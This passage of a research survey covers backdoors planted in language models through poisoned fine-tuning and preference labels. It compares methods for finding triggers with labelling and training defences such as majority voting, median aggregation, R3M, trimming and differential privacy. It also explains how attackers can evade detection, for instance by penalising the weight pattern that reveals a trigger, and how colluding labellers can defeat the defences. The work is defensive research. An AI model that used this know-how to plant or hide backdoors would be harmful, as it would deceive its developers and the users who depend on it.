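Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 models with backdoors, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knows the suspected behaviour but has no training data. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never found the planted one, and instead found generic strings that bypass refusals.

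Trying candidate triggers worked better. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to some 150 test prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But in one model, 97% of the random candidates also produced the behaviour, so a top ranking there did not help identify the trigger. The researchers also put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows only that it stands out once it is there.

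A scanner from Microsoft generates candidate triggers by prompting the model to reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, it depends on memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free samples from a model whose backdoor responds to a topic, and only one was related to that topic. Backdoors planted through preferences may also leave less text to extract, because PPO trains the policy on its own answers and not on the prompts that contain the trigger.

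Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to output their own triggers. The model generates a possible trigger, the researchers add it to harmful requests, and the model receives a reward if it then complies. Before this training, two test models never output any part of the trigger, even in 200 attempts. The ability appeared suddenly during training, within a few steps. A filter based on the recovered triggers then detected triggered prompts with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five types of backdoor.

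In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of the same model amplify similar tokens. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned versions. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

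Attackers who controlled the training process could defeat the method by penalising the model for showing the telltale pattern. When one attacker did this, recovery of the token fell to zero and the backdoor worked as well as before. Labellers don't control training, so this evasion matters less in their case. But finding the token doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

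The five methods need different things from the defender, and only the contest tested backdoors planted through preference data:

| Method | What the defender must have | Tested on poisoned preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing embeddings (Rando and colleagues) | Several models with the same origin and a clean reward model | Yes, with 25% poisoned |
| Ranking candidates (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, the suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | No, fine-tuning |
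| Extracting memorised text (Microsoft) | The model, with access to its internal workings | No, fixed outputs and insecure code |
| Training the model to name its trigger (Shen and colleagues) | The suspected behaviour and the fine-tuning data | Mainly fine-tuning |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | No, fine-tuning |

A developer investigating its own labellers has a large advantage over an outside auditor, because it can check suspected trigger words against the preference data. If a scan returns a hundred suspicious words, the developer can look up the pairs that contain each one, see whether their labels contradict a clean reward model's scores, and list the accounts that supplied them, so even a scan with many false alarms can be useful. A company that trains with a public reward model, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air, may have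 no record of who supplied the labels.

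## Can a reward be learned that no small group controls?

A search for poisoned labels can miss some, so a developer can also limit what an undetected group could achieve by changing how the project collects labels or how the reward model learns from them.

### Three votes per pair

Suppose compromised labellers make up 5% of a workforce and are the only ones who label the prompts in which they have hidden a trigger. They then decide 100% of the comparisons that contain it. If the developer instead sends each comparison to three labellers drawn at random and takes the majority's choice, the compromised labellers hold a majority on only about 0.7% of comparisons, with or without the trigger.

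The group can still influence other pairs, because a single compromised vote decides the outcome when the two honest votes split. The table shows how often the attacker's preferred answer wins a triggered comparison.

| Who labels the triggered pairs | If honest labellers are indifferent | If 90% of honest labellers are opposed |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised labeller who wrote the prompt | 100% | 100% |
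| The writer and two random labellers, by majority | 77.4% | 26.9% |
| One random labeller | 52.5% | 14.5% |
| Three random labellers, by majority | 53.7% | 5.7% |
| Five random labellers, by majority | 54.7% | 2.4% |

Most of the protection comes from taking the choice away from the writer. Extra votes then protect against harmful answers, because most honest labellers reject them, but slightly help an attacker who is promoting a brand. Majority voting exaggerates any lead, and here it raises the brand's reward bonus from 0.10 to 0.15. Keeping only the pairs on which all three labellers agree would raise it to 0.30. If the developer trains on all three votes separately, the bonus stays at 0.10.

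Collecting three votes instead of one on each of 42,500 pairs adds 85,000 labels, which would cost $85,000 to $850,000 at the earlier estimate of $1 to $10 each. With a fixed budget, the dataset would shrink to a third of its size.

The scheme backfires if the group can choose its tasks. The group casts 5% of the 127,500 votes, or 6,375, and two votes are enough to control a pair. If it sent two accounts to the same tasks, it could control about 3,190 pairs, compared with about 310 under random assignment and 2,125 if each pair had only one vote.

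Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified labellers. A group that is 5% of the whole workforce might be 40% of the people qualified to judge chemistry questions in Finnish, and would have a majority of the three votes on 35% of those pairs. The developer could reduce this risk by taking each vote from a different contractor, so that a group working for one contractor never has more than one vote.

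### Separate jobs and separate data

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. This needs no extra labels when each prompt stands alone. They note that Anthropic did not explore it because using a single worker per prompt had given good results. Long conversations are harder to split between two people, since each choice of answer determines how the conversation continues. The writer could still choose which answer to continue from while someone else's choice goes into the training data, but this would require one more judgement per pair of answers.

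Limiting how many pairs each person can label would also help. If nobody could label more than 100 of the 42,500 pairs, corrupting 5% of them would take 22 people, rather than the two needed if each labels 1,700. But the project would need at least 425 labellers, and one person with 22 accounts could still corrupt 5% of the pairs.

A general cap does little to protect a rare trigger, because three people could still supply 212 corrupted pairs. It would be more useful to cap each account's share of the comparisons that contain the same unusual phrase. With a 5% cap, four accounts could decide at most 20% of those comparisons and add a bonus of at most 0.41 for something that honest labellers don't care about.

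Taking fine-tuning data and preference data from separate sources protects against a different problem, in which one group's labels reach both stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend this separation because a clean reward model rarely selected answers that mentioned the target, but they never trained a policy on that model's selections. The policies in the later rounds had been trained with the poisoned reward model, so most of their answers eventually mentioned the target and the clean model had few others to select. The test also covered only one policy model and one training method.

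The June 2026 experiments provide stronger evidence because they trained policies against a clean reward model, and PPO removed nearly all of a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. Getting fine-tuning data and preference data from separate sources does not help if the same people work for both, or if the group's preference data is enough, as it was when flipped labels alone caused exclamation marks to spread.

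### What one dishonest labeller can do

A developer can also change how the reward model combines labels. Many of the proposed methods require a record of who made each choice, which datasets don't always include. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the MultiPref dataset identifies individual labellers while HelpSteer2 does not.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) treat labellers like voters. Each of k labellers has a personal reward, a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labellers. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

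Simply adding up the rewards is not strategyproof. In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total reward if both are honest | Total reward if the first labeller lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When both labellers are honest, answer A wins and gives each of them a reward of 0.5. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, answer B wins. The first labeller's reward rises to 0.75 and the second's falls to zero.

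The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and an existing method then picks an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. The lie succeeds because the honest labellers' preferences are so weak that, even added together, they are no stronger than the strongest preference one labeller can claim.

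No method can completely prevent such lies without a large loss in the worst case. The proof turns a labelling problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more candidates, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two candidates. If the method always follows one labeller, it may pick an answer worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the rest, even when another answer is worth nearly 1 to all k labellers. It then achieves only 1/k of the best possible average, or 10% with ten labellers. Choosing at random between such rules doesn't improve the worst case.

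Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the policy can turn each feature up or down independently of the others. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each labeller's choices.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each labeller, which is wider when the labeller has supplied less data.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
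4. Score each policy by its worst result under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If four labellers give a brand name weights of −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and a fifth claims a weight of 10, the average is 1.96 but the median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the fifth claimed 1,000.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can still let a labeller gain by lying. The possible gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. It also depends on how well each labeller's comparisons cover all the features.

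The guarantee on the policy's quality is much weaker. It includes a term of about k√(d/n), again multiplied by a measure of coverage. With 143 labellers, 300 comparisons each and only ten features, k√(d/n) is about 26 before any constants, so the bound guarantees nothing if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theory also assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, and the paper reports no experiments.

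### What the median does against several colluders

The guarantee considers one labeller at a time and holds everyone else's labels fixed, so it doesn't cover a group. Two labellers can gain by trading votes even when neither could gain alone. In this example, the labellers' weights for two features are:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Labeller 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Labeller 3 | −4 | −4 |

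If everyone is honest, both medians are −1 and the policy reduces both features. If labellers 1 and 2 each claim to want both features, both medians become positive and the policy increases both. Labellers 1 and 2 each gain more on the feature they care about than they lose on the other, while labeller 3 loses heavily. The same trade can work for two people among hundreds if the others are almost evenly split on both features.

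The median still limits how far a small group can move the result. If 5% of labellers report an extreme weight, the result moves from the honest labellers' median to about their 53rd percentile. With 20% it moves to the 63rd, and with 40% to the 83rd. The shift is small when honest labellers agree on the sign of the weight. When they are evenly divided, it can reverse the sign, and in this theory the sign alone determines whether the policy turns a feature fully up or fully down.

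A secret trigger should do badly against a median that gives each labeller account one vote, however many comparisons it submits. Honest labellers who never saw the trigger would give it a weight of about zero, so the median would stay there until half the labellers were compromised. However, the formal guarantee weakens in this case because honest labellers' data doesn't cover the trigger. Someone with ten accounts would also get ten votes.

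### When the wrong labels are few but concentrated

Other methods work without a record of who labelled what. They assume that only a small share of the data is wrong and are designed to reduce the effect of that share.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow an attacker to alter a fixed share of the pairs in any way, including the answers. Their method fits a reward model, sets aside that share of the pairs (those least likely under the model), refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then chooses a policy cautiously, in some versions by considering every reward that fits the remaining data reasonably well.

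The loss in performance provably grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share if the data covers every feature well, and with the square root or fourth root of that share under weaker conditions. The fourth root is a weak guarantee because cutting the corrupted share from 5% to 0.5% reduces its fourth root only from 0.47 to 0.27, and that figure is then multiplied by other factors.

The strongest result requires coverage at least five times the corrupted share. In the simplest case, comparisons that differ in a given feature would have to be at least five times as common as corrupted pairs, so the group could decide no more than a fifth of the comparisons involving its trigger. Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in a simulated grid world and left its effect on language models to future work.

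R3M, the method of Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives every label its own correction, δ, which lets the model attribute a surprising choice to the labeller instead of to the answers:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A penalty of λ·|δ| keeps most corrections at zero. The best correction for a given label is

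δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

This caps the strength of each label's push on the reward gap at λ. With λ = 0.3, the vote for answer A in the example at the start keeps its strength of 0.27, but the strength of the surprising vote for B falls from 0.73 to 0.3.

The cap helps when most honest labellers agree, since the attacker's labels are then the surprising ones. It does harm in the brand example, where honest labellers are indifferent and the trigger wins more than half of its comparisons. The surprising votes are then the honest ones against the brand, and the balance of pushes gives a bonus of

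b = ln((1 + s) / (λ(1 − s)) − 1).

| Trigger share, s | Bonus with ordinary training | Bonus with R3M and λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 3.66 | 4.86 |

Trimming has the same weakness. When the group decided 190 of 200 comparisons, the trigger won 195 and lost 5. A method that discards the least likely pairs would start with the five losses, which are the only evidence against the trigger.

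Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the reward about as accurately as from clean data if the number of wrong labels grows sufficiently more slowly than the dataset. The proof therefore doesn't cover a group that supplies a fixed share of the labels, such as 0.5%. Accuracy here means the average squared error over all comparisons. A bonus of 3.66 on 200 of 42,500 pairs adds only about 0.06 to that average, so a reward model could have a low average error and still contain a strong backdoor.

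R3M beat standard training on three simulated robots. A DPO version of R3M, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation. The simulated errors came from unclear, short-sighted or irrational judgements and from randomly flipped labels, and none was tied to a trigger.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explicitly address coordinated label flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In the simplified DPO policy from their earlier attack, each flip has a fixed effect, so the developer can calculate how much damage a flip could do without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect before training, and a softer version gives those pairs less weight instead. The resulting bound holds for every set of up to K flips, however the attackers coordinate.

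That bound doesn't prove trimming is better than doing nothing. Removing honest pairs also moves the result, and the simplest form of the bound is larger than the largest shift K flips could cause without any defence. To bound the change in the policy, Yang and colleagues divide by the curvature of the loss, which is small for a feature that appears in few pairs, such as a rare trigger. The developer also has to guess K, and the bound doesn't cover attackers who write prompts or answers. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

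### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a more general way to limit each labeller's influence. It adds enough randomness to training that nobody could tell from the finished model what any one labeller chose. Changing all of one person's labels can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra term, so a small ε means no single labeller has much influence.

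The protection weakens quickly as the group grows, because k colluders can multiply the probability by up to e^(kε). At ε = 3, that factor is at most about 20 for one person and more than three million for five. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives how many malicious users a classifier can tolerate before its decision might change. If the classifier chooses option A with probability 0.9 and option B with 0.1, the number of malicious users must be below ln(0.9/0.1)/(2ε), ignoring a small extra term. That allows ten people at ε = 0.1, one at ε = 1 and none at ε = 3.

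Useful reward models currently need a larger ε than that. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protected all of each labeller's choices on a summarisation task with 1,800 labellers who each gave 50 labels. At ε = 3, every method they tried produced a policy that lost more often than it won against the fine-tuned model it started from. At ε = 8, their own method won 63% of comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter model, up from 39%, but by the formula above, the guarantee at that ε does not cover even one labeller.

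Flipping labels at random, the simplest private method, shows why so much of the information in the labels is lost. To protect 50 labels at ε = 8, the developer could keep each label with a probability of only 54%, barely better than a coin toss.

Zhang and colleagues also treat the prompts and answers as public and protect only the labels, so the privacy guarantee wouldn't limit a labeller who writes prompts. They did not test poisoning, and the added noise might hinder real attacks more than the worst-case formula suggests.

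### Separate reward models for separate groups

A developer could also divide the labellers into groups and train one reward model on each group's labels. This adapts Deep Partition Aggregation, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes as training classifiers on separate parts of a dataset and taking a majority vote.

With 21 groups, five compromised labellers can corrupt at most five of the reward models. If at least 16 of the 21 models would prefer answer A without an attack, A still wins by at least 11 to 10 after five switch to B. This works only if the developer divides the labellers into groups, because dividing the pairs of answers at random would let the same five labellers corrupt every model.

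Each model would learn from only about 2,000 of the 42,500 pairs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates the largest workable number of models by dividing the dataset size by the amount of data one model needs to be accurate. Preference labels are noisy, so the workable number of models might be small. The developer should also combine the models' rankings, or rescale their scores and take the median, because one model with very large scores could dominate an average.

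The vote protects individual comparisons, but training can still lead the policy to answers on which the honest models are divided and the corrupted ones decide the result. No published work appears to have tested this design against a backdoor planted by a group of labellers.

Certified defences in general are still far from being applicable to language models. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines partitioning or private training with random noise on the inputs, and gives guarantees against attackers who alter both the training data and the test input. Its experiments are on classifying small images. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) covers attackers who watch the model and adapt, as a group might between rounds of RLHF, but derives bounds only for estimating averages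 and for linear classifiers.

### Honest minorities

These methods can also suppress the preferences of an honest minority. Suppose a community makes up 10% of the labellers and prefers answer B, while everyone else prefers A. With one vote per pair, B wins 10% of the time. With a majority vote among three labellers, B wins 2.8% of the time, and with five, 0.9%. A reward model trained on the majority's choices would be given little evidence that anyone prefers B.

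A median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If nine labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the tenth, who relies on a screen reader, gives it 5, the average is 0.41 and the median is −0.1. The average reflects the tenth labeller's greater need, but a dishonest labeller could raise it just as much by reporting the same weight.

Zhang and colleagues' method can exclude labellers entirely. At each training step, it compares the average update produced by each sampled labeller's choices and ignores anyone whose update is close to those of fewer than half the others. This could repeatedly exclude a minority with consistent views. It would probably keep colluders who label honestly except when the trigger is present, since their average update would look normal. Removing labellers can change a dataset considerably even without an attack, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they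 removed the most inconsistent ones.

Whether outvoting a minority is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers, who may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. In the first role, a labeller who departs from the designers' instructions has made an error, and outvoting that labeller corrects it. In the second, the minority may be the only people who know the answer, as when only speakers of a dialect recognise an insult. In the third, a fair vote may overrule the minority, but a developer who drops their labels as outliers denies them a vote.

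Random assignment, identity checks and caps on individual workloads are easier to justify than trimming because they apply to all labellers regardless of their preferences. If a developer still suspects a group, it can recruit new labellers from the same community through a different contractor and show them the disputed pairs. People who share a real preference should make similar choices, while honest newcomers would have no reason to respond to a secret trigger.
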